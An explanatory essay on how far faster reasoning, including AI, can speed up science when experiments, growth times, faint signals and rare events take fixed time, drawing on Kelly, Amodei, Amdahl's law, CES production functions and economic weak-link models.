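# Experiment time as a limit on how far intelligence can speed up science and technology

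## What does it mean to say that experiments, not thinking, set the pace of science?

Greater intelligence, in people or machines, should speed up science and technology, but writers disagree about how much. Experiments and observations take time no matter how clever the researcher is, so some writers conclude that beyond a certain point more intelligence would hardly help. Others reply that a better reasoner would need fewer experiments or would invent quicker ones.

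Suppose a microbiologist wants a bacterium to live on a sugar it cannot normally digest. She alters a gene, spreads the cells on a plate in the afternoon and leaves them to grow for sixteen hours. She cannot choose the next gene to alter until she sees which colonies have grown. She expects to need ten rounds of this.

*Cognitive work* is everything in the project that she can do without physical work: reading, reasoning, designing the next plate, analysing the last one and writing up. *Experiment latency* is the time from starting an experiment to having its result, here sixteen hours. *Throughput* is the number of experiments she finishes per unit of time. Raising throughput doesn't reduce latency. With forty plates in the incubator she gets forty results a night, but each still takes sixteen hours. *Serial depth* is the number of experiments that must run one after another because each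 depends on the result of the last, here ten. Ten rounds of sixteen hours take 160 hours. This is the project's *non-compressible time*, the part of its duration that no amount of cognitive work can shorten while the method (the strain, the plates and the plan of ten rounds) stays the same. A strain that grew twice as fast, or a plan with six rounds, would change it.

A *binding constraint* is the input that limits output, so adding more of the other inputs gains little or nothing. If the microbiologist can read each plate and prepare the next in a morning, growth is the binding constraint, and a colleague to help her think would hardly shorten the project. But if she needs three weeks of thought after each plate to decide what to change, a faster-growing strain would make almost no difference, because her thinking is the binding constraint.

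### Three claims that people run together

The claim that experiments set the pace of science may mean only that a project has some minimum duration above zero. To support this, one must show that the project includes a process that runs at its own speed, that nobody could have worked out the result from existing knowledge, and that the next step depends on that result. The microbiologist's project meets these conditions, as do many others. But the claim is true however short the minimum is, so it holds even for a ten-year project with a minimum of two weeks.

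A much larger claim is that the minimum lies close to today's pace. Evidence for it would have to come from accounts of how much time in real projects goes to waiting for results, and how much to reading, grant applications, wrong ideas or idle equipment. A Semafor technology newsletter of July 2026 predicts that robots will take over jobs such as handling mice and slicing tissue, so that every laboratory could run around the clock. If so, the present pace depends partly on staffing. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026), describes two AI systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that did in hours the literature review, hypothesis work and data interpretation that normally take a team weeks or months. That saving shortens a project by a lot only if this work took up a lot of the project. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) notes that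 biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial immune mechanism behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. Slow-growing cultures are unlikely to explain that whole delay, though one would need to check that no other necessary tool was missing.

The strongest version of the claim is that, beyond some level, more intelligence adds nothing. A natural test would give researchers or machines of different ability the same apparatus and the same number of experiments, and see whether the more able ones eventually stop getting better results. If the method is fixed, the claim holds because the project has a minimum length. Once the microbiologist's cognitive work takes almost no time, speeding it up further cannot bring the project below 160 hours. But an intelligent researcher may also change the method, so the full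 claim also assumes that better reasoners eventually run out of better methods. Nobody can test that directly for reasoners far above the human level until some exist.

### Kelly's "Thinkism" and the reply to it

The dispute took much of its present form in September 2008, when Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, published *Thinkism* on his blog, The Technium. He was arguing against the idea of the Singularity, a predicted point at which machines smarter than people design even smarter ones, and technical problems are solved so quickly that nobody can imagine beforehand what comes after.

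Kelly was criticizing a scenario from an essay by the Singularity Institute, a group that promoted work on smarter-than-human AI. In it, a new AI absorbs the internet's unused computing power within hours. A few hours later it solves the protein folding problem (how a chain of amino acids takes up its shape) for artificial proteins. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers a set of proteins that, once mixed, assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. The wait for synthesis and delivery is only two days because the scenario has a serial depth of one. The proteins work on the first attempt, so the AI doesn't have to learn from a failed batch.

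Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that one can solve a problem just by thinking about it well enough. He argues that nobody could find out how a cell ages by reading and thinking about the whole scientific literature, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. Someone has to produce the data through experiments on living organisms, which take years, months or at least days, and a more intelligent experimenter can't make a cell's metabolism run faster.

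Kelly's example from physics differs in that much of the wait is for somebody to build a machine. He says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He also anticipates the answer that computers could simulate the atom or the cell. He grants that such simulations will come and that they will run many times faster than the real thing. But researchers must then test the simulation against the real atom or cell, and that test can go no faster than the real thing does.

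This makes a good case that many projects have a minimum duration, and that for something like a cure for ageing the minimum is well above two days. It does not show that projects now take close to the minimum time, and Kelly never says that they do. He has no doubt that a highly intelligent machine would accelerate science, hopes the acceleration will be significant, and expects the machine to ask questions no human would ask. He also thinks it very possible that such a machine will appear by 2045. Only the collider example includes the claim that more intelligence adds nothing, and that claim covers one field with the apparatus held fixed.

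His argument is not enough to support his claim that readers need not worry about the Singularity in their lifetime. It rules out a cure for ageing in two days, but not in ten years. To rule out ten years, he would have to estimate how many successive experiments the cure needs and how long each one takes, and the closest he comes to a figure is "many generations of experiments on living organisms".

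*Think Twice* (2013), a blog reply to Kelly, splits the issue into two questions. The first is how hard it is for a given reasoner to reach a given conclusion from given data. The second is whether anyone can run experiments faster than people are used to.

The reply argues that a more intelligent or more specialised reasoner needs less information to reach the same conclusion, and it lists inventions, such as the hot-air balloon, that came centuries after their materials were available. In one of its examples, half of the people in a study recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits. This example is weaker than it looks, because those people already knew Napoleon's face and only needed to pick him out from the faces they remembered. The same number of pixels could not have shown them what an unknown man looked like, and a biologist who wants to learn how a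 cell ages mostly lacks this kind of prior knowledge.

*Think Twice* proposes running each experiment faster and more efficiently, running many in parallel, and choosing the most useful ones to run. Its most concrete example is a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once with 23 nanolitres of each. This raises throughput but need not shorten any single test, so a project that consists of screening compounds gains enormously, while a project with ten rounds that each depend on the last may gain rather little. To shorten individual tests, the reply suggests smaller experiments, and chemical networks that would imitate a cell's processes at higher speed. Kelly's point about simulations applies again here, since somebody would have to check the fast network against a slow cell. The reply also suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would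 need a thousand to uncover, but it does not derive that ratio.

The reply's argument from the Second World War is a stronger answer to Kelly. According to the reply, people invented radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in six years of war, and innovation ran perhaps three to four times faster than before, although every external process kept its usual speed. The list is generous, since engineers had working radar and jet engines before the war began, and the reply's estimate of the speedup is by its own account subjective. Still, even a rough factor of three is directly relevant to whether peacetime research was already taking close to the minimum possible time.

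The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. *Think Twice* accepts that physical experiments will have to verify any model, and Kelly accepts that science would speed up. They disagree about how much it would speed up, and neither has a way to estimate that.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In 2024 Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, adapted an idea from economics to this question. He asks about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning the extra progress that more or better reasoning brings while the other inputs stay fixed. An air force, for example, needs both planes and pilots, and once it is out of planes, hiring more pilots does not help much. Amodei assumes a machine that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, and can direct experiments through laboratory robots or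 people. The returns to its intelligence will be high for some tasks and low for others, depending on which other input is scarce.

He guesses at five such factors. The "speed of the outside world" combines experiment latency and serial depth, because cells, animals, hardware and other people respond at their own rate, and many experiments build on earlier ones. A major project such as a cure for cancer may therefore take a minimum amount of time that more intelligence can't reduce. The "need for data" is the collider problem, since particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. "Intrinsic complexity" refers to chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially, so even a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. "Constraints from humans" include clinical trial law, people's reluctance to change their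 habits, and the behaviour of governments. "Physical laws" are the hardest limits, such as the speed of light or the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Of the five limits, only the speed of the outside world is strictly a matter of waiting for results. More time would not overcome chaos: a physicist with an extra century still could not predict the motion of three orbiting bodies much further ahead. Legal delays can be long, but a legislature can change the law, whereas the length of a cell cycle is fixed by nature. When someone says that intelligence will hit a bottleneck, it matters which of the five they mean.

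Amodei uses this list to reject two extreme views. The first is that a superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He thinks this is false because building hardware and running biological experiments are subject to physical and practical limits, however intelligent the system in charge. The second is that real-world data or social factors already limit the rate of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He names the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised this view, though he doubts that they fully hold it. Against this view, he says he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse it. Taken alone, this claim rests on his own judgement, and his company sells the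 kind of system he is describing, so the argument has to depend more on cases like the CRISPR delay.

Amodei also separates the short run from the long run. A constraint that is hard today may soften once someone works on it. Biologists who now need live animals might find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish, physicists might build a bigger accelerator, and better science might make clinical trials cheaper or less necessary. Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, and intelligence to be used to get around them over time, except where physical law prevents it. He accepts that minimum durations exist but denies that today's pace is close to them, and guesses that biology could speed up at least tenfold. He also expects the returns to intelligence to diminish as it grows, so he thinks AI systems that build better AI systems will matter less to the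 rest of science than many people imagine.

However, a list of bottlenecks doesn't show how long each will last. Amodei writes of experiments that researchers must repeat an "irreducible" number of times to learn things that nobody can deduce logically, but he gives no method for finding that number. A sceptic could accept his whole framework and still put the number five times higher than he does.

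### DeBardeleben's scarcity inversion

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) considers which scarce resources a laboratory should invest in if AI can do almost all computer-based scientific work more quickly, more cheaply and to a higher standard than people. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, assumes this premise without defending it. Expert time now limits every part of research, and institutions ration it. Under the premise, another hypothesis or analysis would cost little compared with the experiment needed to test it. Four other things would become scarce: the selection of questions worth pursuing, physical access to experiments and observations, the validation of claims, and the institutional authority to act on those claims and answer for the outcome. DeBardeleben calls this change the scarcity inversion.

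He illustrates it with a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut these to forty. The program chooses six to synthesise, and only two fit the instrument schedule. Researchers must then link the measurements to calibration records, each sample's processing history and the models' assumptions before anyone can claim success. A project leader may still have to choose between the candidate the team would learn most from and the one that matters most for an urgent mission.

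The bottleneck in this example is throughput. Each measurement might take only an afternoon, but the campaign would still be slow because the instrument holds only two samples. A laboratory can buy a second instrument, so this limit is easier to relax than the time an overnight culture needs to grow. Other limits on physical access are firmer. Telescopes have limited observing schedules, an instrument may need a safety review before it can run, and some missed observations can't be repeated. DeBardeleben thinks that laboratories in which agents choose and run the experiments will help most where people can standardise specimens and protocols, and much less in fields that depend on unique observations or large facilities. He exempts pure mathematics and parts of computer science, where both the search and the decisive check can run on a computer.

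The paper is a thought experiment and does not measure how often facility time is the binding constraint in real programs. It suggests that an organisation could find out by looking for the stage that already produces work faster than the next stage can absorb it, then asking which resource now sets the pace. It also suggests that the answer may differ between programs in the same laboratory.

DeBardeleben raises a serious objection to his own thesis. Selecting questions and validating claims both involve reasoning, so capable agents should make them easier, and two of the four scarcities would then shrink as reasoning becomes easier. He answers that some of what these tasks need can't come from reasoning, however good it is. "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model", he writes, and authority has to come from an institution.

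That answer seems right, but it narrows the thesis considerably. Selection and validation stay scarce only to the extent that they require new measurements or someone accountable, so the thesis now rests on physical access and authority. The answer also leaves open how many new measurements a project needs. A careful reasoner might predict some of the results from older data, and making those measurements would add little. DeBardeleben acknowledges that machine reasoning may eventually extract far more from the available evidence than it does today.

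## How much can faster thinking shorten research if experiments stay slow?

For a single project there is a simple formula for this, as long as the research method stays the same. Take away the project's non-compressible time, and the rest is compressible time, which shrinks as the researchers think faster. The *acceleration factor* of the compressible part is its old duration divided by its new one. Then

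new total time = compressible time ÷ acceleration factor + non-compressible time

As thinking gets faster, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays where it is. The project can therefore never take less than its non-compressible time, and its overall speed-up can never exceed

old total time ÷ non-compressible time

Suppose the microbiologist, whose ten rounds each take sixteen hours of bacterial growth, also needs eight hours after each round to read the plate and prepare the next. The project takes 240 hours. Faster thinking can't shorten the 160 hours of growth, so it can make the project at most 1.5 times as fast. If she thinks ten times as fast, the project takes 168 hours, and thinking even faster can save at most eight more. If she instead needs three weeks of thought after each plate at her original speed, the project takes 5,200 hours, and faster thinking can make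 it up to 32.5 times as fast, even though the bacteria grow at the same rate.

Computer scientists know this result as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument at a computing conference in 1967. Running a program on many processors speeds up only the work that the processors can share. If a twentieth of the program's running time goes to steps that must run one after another, even unlimited processors can't make it more than twenty times as fast.

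### A 36-month project

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to biomedicine in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They imagined a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work in the laboratory. Three of those 12 months go to biological processes that nobody can speed up, such as the growth of cells or tumours.

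The team considered two levels of AI. Current systems, once researchers use them widely, might double the speed of both kinds of work. A far more capable future system that also ran the laboratory's robots might make cognitive work 100 times as fast and physical work 25 times as fast, apart from the three fixed months. The project would then last this many months:

| | Physical work at today's speed | Physical work 2x faster | Physical work 25x faster |
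|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work at today's speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2x faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100x faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Making only the thinking a hundred times faster cuts the project to 12.2 months, about a third of its original length. Even faster thinking can't shorten it much further, because the physical work still takes 12 months. Thinking a thousand times faster than today would save less than one additional week.

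If physical work speeds up as well as thinking, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up. The maximum speed-up rises from threefold to twelvefold, because only the biological waits are now fixed. Those waits take three months, which was 8% of the original project and is 83% of the new one. Shortening them by one month would now save more time than making both thinking and robots infinitely fast, which would save only the other 0.6 months.

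The tenfold figure depends almost entirely on the three months of fixed laboratory time, a number the team chose for the example rather than measured. The same AI would make the project only 5.6 times as fast if six of the twelve laboratory months were fixed, and 21 times as fast if one were. Anyone applying the model to a real field would first need to find out how much of its laboratory time is fixed.

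### Where the acceleration factors come from

The factors of 2, 25 and 100 come from Hebenstreit and colleagues' review of recent publications, which found 20 usable figures in 16 sources. Eight of the figures concern cognitive work. Five of these range from 1.3 to 3 and mostly describe people who used AI as an assistant, for example in consulting, professional writing or programming. The other three range from 130 to 225 and describe AI systems that did a whole task alone. One system wrote Wikipedia-style articles on scientific topics in eight minutes each, while human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours. Another went from a literature search to finished computational experiments in about eight hours, compared with 7 to 14 weeks for people.

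The team set its upper factor at 100, below all three of these figures. But each figure comes from one kind of task that suited the system, while the model applies the factor to all 24 months of cognitive work, including parts where nobody has reported such a gain. The figures can also overstate the time saved if people must check the output, as when an article takes eight minutes to write and a day to verify. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and also that researchers may be more likely to publish large speed-ups than small ones.

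The twelve figures for physical work range from 1.5 to 100, and several of the large ones measure throughput. For instance, a robotic chemist did 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times the manual rate, largely by handling sixteen samples at once and working around the clock. This gain shortens a project by a factor of 40 only if no experiment has to wait for another's results.

Emerald Cloud Lab, a company in the review that lets scientists run experiments remotely in an automated laboratory, claims to produce publishable data 90 times as fast as usual, in 24 hours instead of three months. It also claims to roughly halve the time to publication, from 1.96 years to one year. Both are marketing claims, but the gap between the two speedups is the kind we would expect from Amdahl's law.

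### What eight researchers reported

To compare the invented project with real ones, the team surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers who had each led or coordinated a study published between 2020 and 2025 in a prominent journal such as *Nature* or *Immunity*. Their projects had lasted 72 months on average, twice as long as the invented one, and tasks that the team classed as cognitive took up 73% of the time. Carrying out the experiments took about 20 months, publication nearly 14 and data analysis about 12. On these averages, if cognitive work took no time, a project would be about 3.6 times as fast.

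The limit of 3.6 is probably too high, because the cognitive tasks include a lot of waiting for other people. Publication and ethics approval both count as cognitive, although Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks and another in which reviewers spent only about six hours on each review per round. A research team that thinks faster still has to wait for its reviewers. If we assume that neither publication nor ethics approval can be sped up, the limit falls to about 2.0. That is a little too low, since revising a paper is cognitive work and journals could use AI reviewers. A slow journal also doesn't have to delay the next project, because other scientists can read a preprint.

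The survey then asked the researchers whether the factors of 100 and 25 would have been plausible for their own project if everyone involved, from their own group to the journal editors, had had the most capable AI. All seven who answered for experiment design thought the factor too high, as did seven of eight for hypothesis generation and seven of eight for carrying out experiments. They were more willing to accept a hundredfold gain in routine work. Five of eight accepted it for data analysis, four of eight for writing the manuscript, and four of seven for ethics approval. If they are right, AI would speed up cognitive work least in choosing what to test and how.

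All eight researchers thought that the scientific community's ability to take up new tools would be at least a moderate bottleneck, and six called it major or crucial. They disagreed much more about biological and physical time limits, which three rated crucial and one insignificant. A researcher who had needed blood samples from 200 people and another who had studied an effect three months after an intervention both rated these limits crucial, but a researcher whose samples were already stored would have had little reason to.

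Eight people are too few to represent biomedicine, and all of them had projects that were published in a good journal. They also saw the published acceleration factors before judging them, which may have raised their answers. Their reported timelines are more useful than their forecasts because the timelines describe work they had already done.

### From one project to a whole field

Real teams don't work strictly in sequence. People plan one experiment while another runs, and equipment stands idle while they plan. Hebenstreit and colleagues think these departures from their model roughly cancel out, but they haven't measured this. Across a field with thousands of projects, people can also shift money between thinking and testing. Economists model this with a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of the inputs.

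Suppose a field advances in steps, and each step needs a spell of reasoning followed by an experiment. Let R be the number of steps per year that the field could take if experiments were instantaneous, and E the number it could take if reasoning were. Each step then takes 1/R + 1/E years, so the field's progress per year is

Y = 1 ÷ (1/R + 1/E)

This is a special case of the *CES production function*. The letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution, and the general form is

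Y = [s·R^ρ + (1 − s)·E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R, E and Y are all multiples of their present levels, so each equals 1 today. The weight s is reasoning's share of total cost, or of total time if we count in months. ρ determines the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If reasoning becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, researchers will use about σ% more reasoning per experiment.

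When thinking and testing strictly alternate, ρ = −1, because R and E enter the formula as 1/R and 1/E. The elasticity is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, and the formula is equivalent to Amdahl's law. If s = 2/3, the cognitive share of the 36-month project, and R increases a hundredfold, the speed-up is about 2.9, the same as in the table of months.

At the other extreme, reasoning and experiments overlap completely, and the slower of the two determines the pace of research. Y is then the smaller of R and E, and the elasticity is 0. Overlap gets more done than alternation at any given pair of speeds, but extra intelligence can improve it less, because once reasoning is faster than experiments, speeding it up further saves no time.

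Whenever the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative, and R^ρ shrinks towards zero as R grows. Even with unlimited reasoning, progress can't exceed

Y = E × (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

so only more or better experiments can raise it further. How much this matters depends on the elasticity. Here is one case, a field in which reasoning makes up two thirds of the cost and the supply of experiments stays fixed:

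| Elasticity of substitution | Progress with 100 times the reasoning | Progress with unlimited reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.3 | 1.6x | 1.6x |
| 0.5 | 2.9x | 3x |
| 0.75 | 9.2x | 27x |
| 0.9 | 16x | about 19,700x |
| 1 | 22x | no limit |

Every row except the last has a cap. But at an elasticity of 0.9 the cap is nearly 20,000 times today's pace, so it would hardly affect a field with a hundred times the reasoning. Someone who argues that intelligence will soon stop helping science therefore has to show that the elasticity is about one half or lower, not just below 1. There is no good estimate for science in general, and the attempts to measure the elasticity directly concern researchers and computing power in AI companies.

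### Weak links

Economists have studied the same mathematics with many inputs instead of two. An essential input that is hard to replace or improve is a *weak link*, and it limits total output however plentiful the other inputs become.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) builds on the economist William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that industries with fast-rising productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming became far more productive, and people now spend most of their money on things that have improved more slowly. Growth then depends less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Computers do arithmetic about a hundred billion times as fast as they did in the Second World War, but economic growth has not sped up. Power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics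 limits how much more efficient they can get.

Aghion and colleagues then treated research as a bundle of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. If machines take over some of these tasks and then no more, the tasks left to humans soon limit the pace of research. Under their usual assumption that new ideas get harder to find, research output is higher than before but doesn't grow faster in the long run. Growth stays higher only if machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, so that the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer of them.

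They also asked what would follow if a machine improved its own intelligence without limit. They divided work into cognitive and physical tasks and found that the answer depends on the equation linking intelligence to productivity in physical tasks. Economic output explodes along with intelligence if a cleverer machine can always find better ways of doing physical work, but not if physical productivity has a ceiling. The chapter presents both possibilities without data to decide between them. Kelly and *Think Twice* disagree about much the same question.

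In the preliminary draft *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify the effect of weak links in the US economy. They apply the formula given above for unlimited reasoning to other parts of the economy. Software accounts for about 2% of US economic output. If every task that software now does became infinitely productive, output would rise by only about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. If cognitive labour, which they put at a third of output, became infinitely productive, output would rise by less than a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. At an elasticity of 0.75, output would more than triple.

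Their case for a low elasticity rests partly on estimates of how easily machines replace workers, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be even lower, since these estimates also reflect firms handing over whole tasks to machines. They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, while the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If the elasticity were above 1, firms would have spent a larger share on computing as it got cheaper. This is decent evidence about the economy as a whole, but we can't infer much from it about whether a biologist can replace an experiment with reasoning.

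In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, future growth depends heavily on how fast automation spreads. If AI continues the pattern of past automation in private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

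The weak links in these simulations are tasks that people still do, which machines could in principle take over. The model has no experiments that take a fixed time, such as an overnight culture, which would remain a weak link even if a robot did the microbiologist's job. Research in the model turns spending into ideas with diminishing returns but no delay. So the slow scenario isn't evidence that experiments limit growth, and the fast scenario leaves out the kind of limit Kelly had in mind.

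*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) has the same gap. Jones writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, and that large gains will come only after machines have removed the vast majority of weak links. But choosing a hypothesis is cognitive work, like choosing questions in DeBardeleben's paper, and an AI that did it well would not speed up the experiment.

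Readers of this work disagree mainly about how long the weak links will last. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) describes Jones's reasons for expecting a modest effect as strong. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to the question of how long weak links will last. All three discuss the pace of automation, so even if the optimists are right about that pace, experiment latency could still make their forecasts wrong.

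### A better reasoner may choose a different plan

All these formulas assume a fixed list of experiments. Amdahl's law assumes the program stays the same, the 36-month project keeps its twelve months of laboratory work, and the cap in the CES function holds only while E is fixed. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out replacing living organisms with computer models and using AI to pick fewer, more informative experiments. They say either could shorten the three months that dominate their result.

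In computing, John Gustafson objected in 1988 that Amdahl's law holds the size of the problem fixed, whereas people who get more processors tend to take on larger problems. Similarly, researchers who thought a hundred times as fast could do the same amount of thinking in less time, or they could think much more between experiments.

The microbiologist may finish sooner if she uses her faster thinking to plan better experiments rather than to spend less time thinking. If she keeps her plan of ten rounds and thinks a hundred times as fast, the project takes just under 161 hours. If she instead keeps thinking for the full eight hours after each plate, she gets as much thinking done as she used to in 800 hours. Suppose this lets her finish in six rounds. The project then takes 144 hours, less than the supposed minimum of 160. In the CES function, the better plan counts as an increase in E, since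 each experiment now brings more progress, so reasoning would raise the input that was supposed to limit its effect.

We can't tell from the example whether a hundred times as much thought would save four rounds, nine, or none. One of the eight surveyed researchers gave a reason to think the savings could be large. Their team had spent 12 months of laboratory work trying to optimise the wrong thing. A better decision at the start might have avoided those months, which no acceleration factor in the formula would have removed. But the researcher doubted that an AI with only human judgement, however fast, would have made a better decision.

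## What decides how long an experiment takes?

Hebenstreit and colleagues set aside three months of their imagined project for biology that nobody can speed up. Real researchers also wait for other things, such as a part still in the factory, a permit, or enough light to tell a faint galaxy from noise. Physics determines some of these waits, the current state of engineering determines others, and some exist only because of rules that people could change. Even when physics causes a wait, it usually determines only part of its length.

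### Growth and chemical reactions

The microbiologist waits sixteen hours for a colony she can see. A colony becomes visible at roughly ten million cells, which a single cell reaches after about 23 doublings. If her strain doubles every 40 minutes, that takes between fifteen and sixteen hours. Each doubling takes time because a cell must copy its DNA and build a second set of parts before it divides. The number of doublings she has to wait for depends on how small a colony she can detect. With a microscope camera that could spot a colony of a thousand cells, she would have her answer after ten doublings, in under seven hours. She could also switch to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles in about ten minutes under good conditions, and see colonies by eye in four hours.

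In many experiments, researchers have fewer choices. Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to double, and researchers studying them can't always use bacteria instead. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite several reviews of automated laboratories in which robots speed up handling but don't change growth rates or enzyme speeds. But they also cite an automated materials laboratory that reportedly cut the time for sintering, the baking that fuses a powder into a solid, to ten minutes from between two and six hours.

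In *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Amodei's essay, one commenter asks how anyone could become confident that there is no way at all around most of the bottlenecks he describes. The sintering case suggests that people should be cautious about calling a duration fixed, though it doesn't show that every slow process has a shortcut.

### Ten years of wear in seven weeks

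A manufacturer may need to know whether an electronic part will last ten years, and can't wait ten years to find out. Engineers therefore heat the part, because most of the chemical reactions that wear things out run faster when hot. They estimate how much faster from a formula that the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius applied to reaction rates in 1889. The rate is proportional to exp(−Ea/kT), where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. Ea is the *activation energy*, the energy that the atoms involved need before they can react. Dividing the rate in the oven by the rate in normal use gives

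acceleration factor = exp[(Ea ÷ k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Suppose the part normally runs at 55 °C, or 328 K, and fails through a reaction with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts. A laboratory tests it in an oven at 125 °C, or 398 K. The bracketed temperature term is 0.000536 and Ea ÷ k is about 8,120, so the exponent is 4.35 and the acceleration factor is about 78. The test then reproduces ten years of use in 47 days.

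The calculation assumes that heat only speeds up the failure that would have happened anyway, but sometimes heat causes a different one. For example, a plastic casing that would have lasted for decades at 55 °C may soften at 125 °C, and the manufacturer then rejects a sound part.

The opposite error is worse. Suppose the part also suffers from corrosion with an activation energy of only 0.3 electronvolts. The oven speeds this up about 6.5 times, so 47 days of testing cause only as much corrosion as ten months of normal use. If the corrosion destroys the part after five years, the test won't reveal the failure, and customers will discover it halfway through the promised lifetime.

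A hotter oven saves more time but makes the assumption riskier. At 150 °C the formula gives a factor of about 260, which would cut the test to two weeks if the heat causes no new kinds of failure. Engineers can test at several temperatures and cut open the failed parts to see why they failed, and someone who understands the chemistry well can guess which failures to look for. The only complete check is to run some parts at 55 °C for ten years, though the manufacturer can do this while selling the part. Kelly's objection to simulations is similar.

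### Faint signals

Even when the process being studied is fast, an experiment can take a long time if the signal is so weak that researchers must average many readings. Suppose an astronomer's detector takes one reading a second, and the signal is a tenth as large as the random noise in each reading. Averaging N independent readings reduces the noise by a factor of √N. To make the signal five times as large as the noise, she needs 50², or 2,500, readings, which take about 42 minutes. If the signal were ten times fainter, she would need a hundred times as many readings, which would take almost three days.

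Random error falls only with the square root of measuring time, and cleverer analysis can't improve on that once it uses all the information in the readings. The amount of noise in each reading depends mostly on engineering. A detector with half the noise would need a quarter of the time, as would a telescope that doubled the signal without adding noise.

### Rare events and the size of the detector

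Some theories that unite the forces of nature predict that protons eventually decay, though so rarely that nobody has ever seen it happen. Physicists can't make a proton decay sooner, but they can expect to see a decay sooner if they watch more protons. A kiloton (a thousand tonnes) of water contains about 3.3 × 10³² protons. If protons lived for 10³⁴ years on average, a kiloton of water would produce one decay about every 30 years, and 22.5 kilotons would produce one about every 16 months. The expected number of decays depends on the *exposure*, the mass multiplied by the years of watching.

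Super-Kamiokande is a tank of very pure water in a Japanese mine, lined with sensors that would pick up the flash from a decay. One decay its physicists look for would turn a proton into a positron, which is a positively charged electron, and a neutral pion, a short-lived particle. Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues, in *Search for Proton Decay via p → e⁺π⁰*, reported an early search in 1998. The collaboration has since repeated it with more data in *Search for Proton Decay via p → e⁺π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰* (2009) and in papers with nearly the same title from 2016 and 2020. They have found no such decay, so they can only say how long protons must live at the least if they decay in this way:

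| Year | Exposure (kiloton-years) | Lower limit on the lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.5 | 1.6 × 10³³ |
| 2009 | 140.9 | 8.2 × 10³³ |
| 2016 | 306 | 1.6 × 10³⁴ |
| 2020 | 450 | 2.4 × 10³⁴ |

The exposure grew almost eighteenfold between the first search and the last, and the limit grew fifteenfold. When physicists expect to detect an average of 2.3 decays, they have only a 10% chance of seeing none. So if they see none, they can rule out, at 90% confidence, roughly any lifetime short enough to produce an average of at least 2.3 detections. Doubling the exposure doubles the expected detections for any given lifetime, so it also doubles the longest lifetime they can rule out.

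The current exposure of 450 kiloton-years took 22 years to collect. A tank ten times as large could have collected it in about two years, plus the time needed to build the tank. Similarly, medical researchers can shorten a trial that depends on enough heart attacks occurring by enrolling more patients.

Better analysis also shortened the wait. Physicists had long ignored events near the wall of the tank, where they are harder to interpret, and used only the inner 22.5 kilotons. For the 2020 search they learned to use 27.2 kilotons, which added 78 kiloton-years from data they had already recorded. Gaining that much with the old method would have taken about three and a half more years of running.

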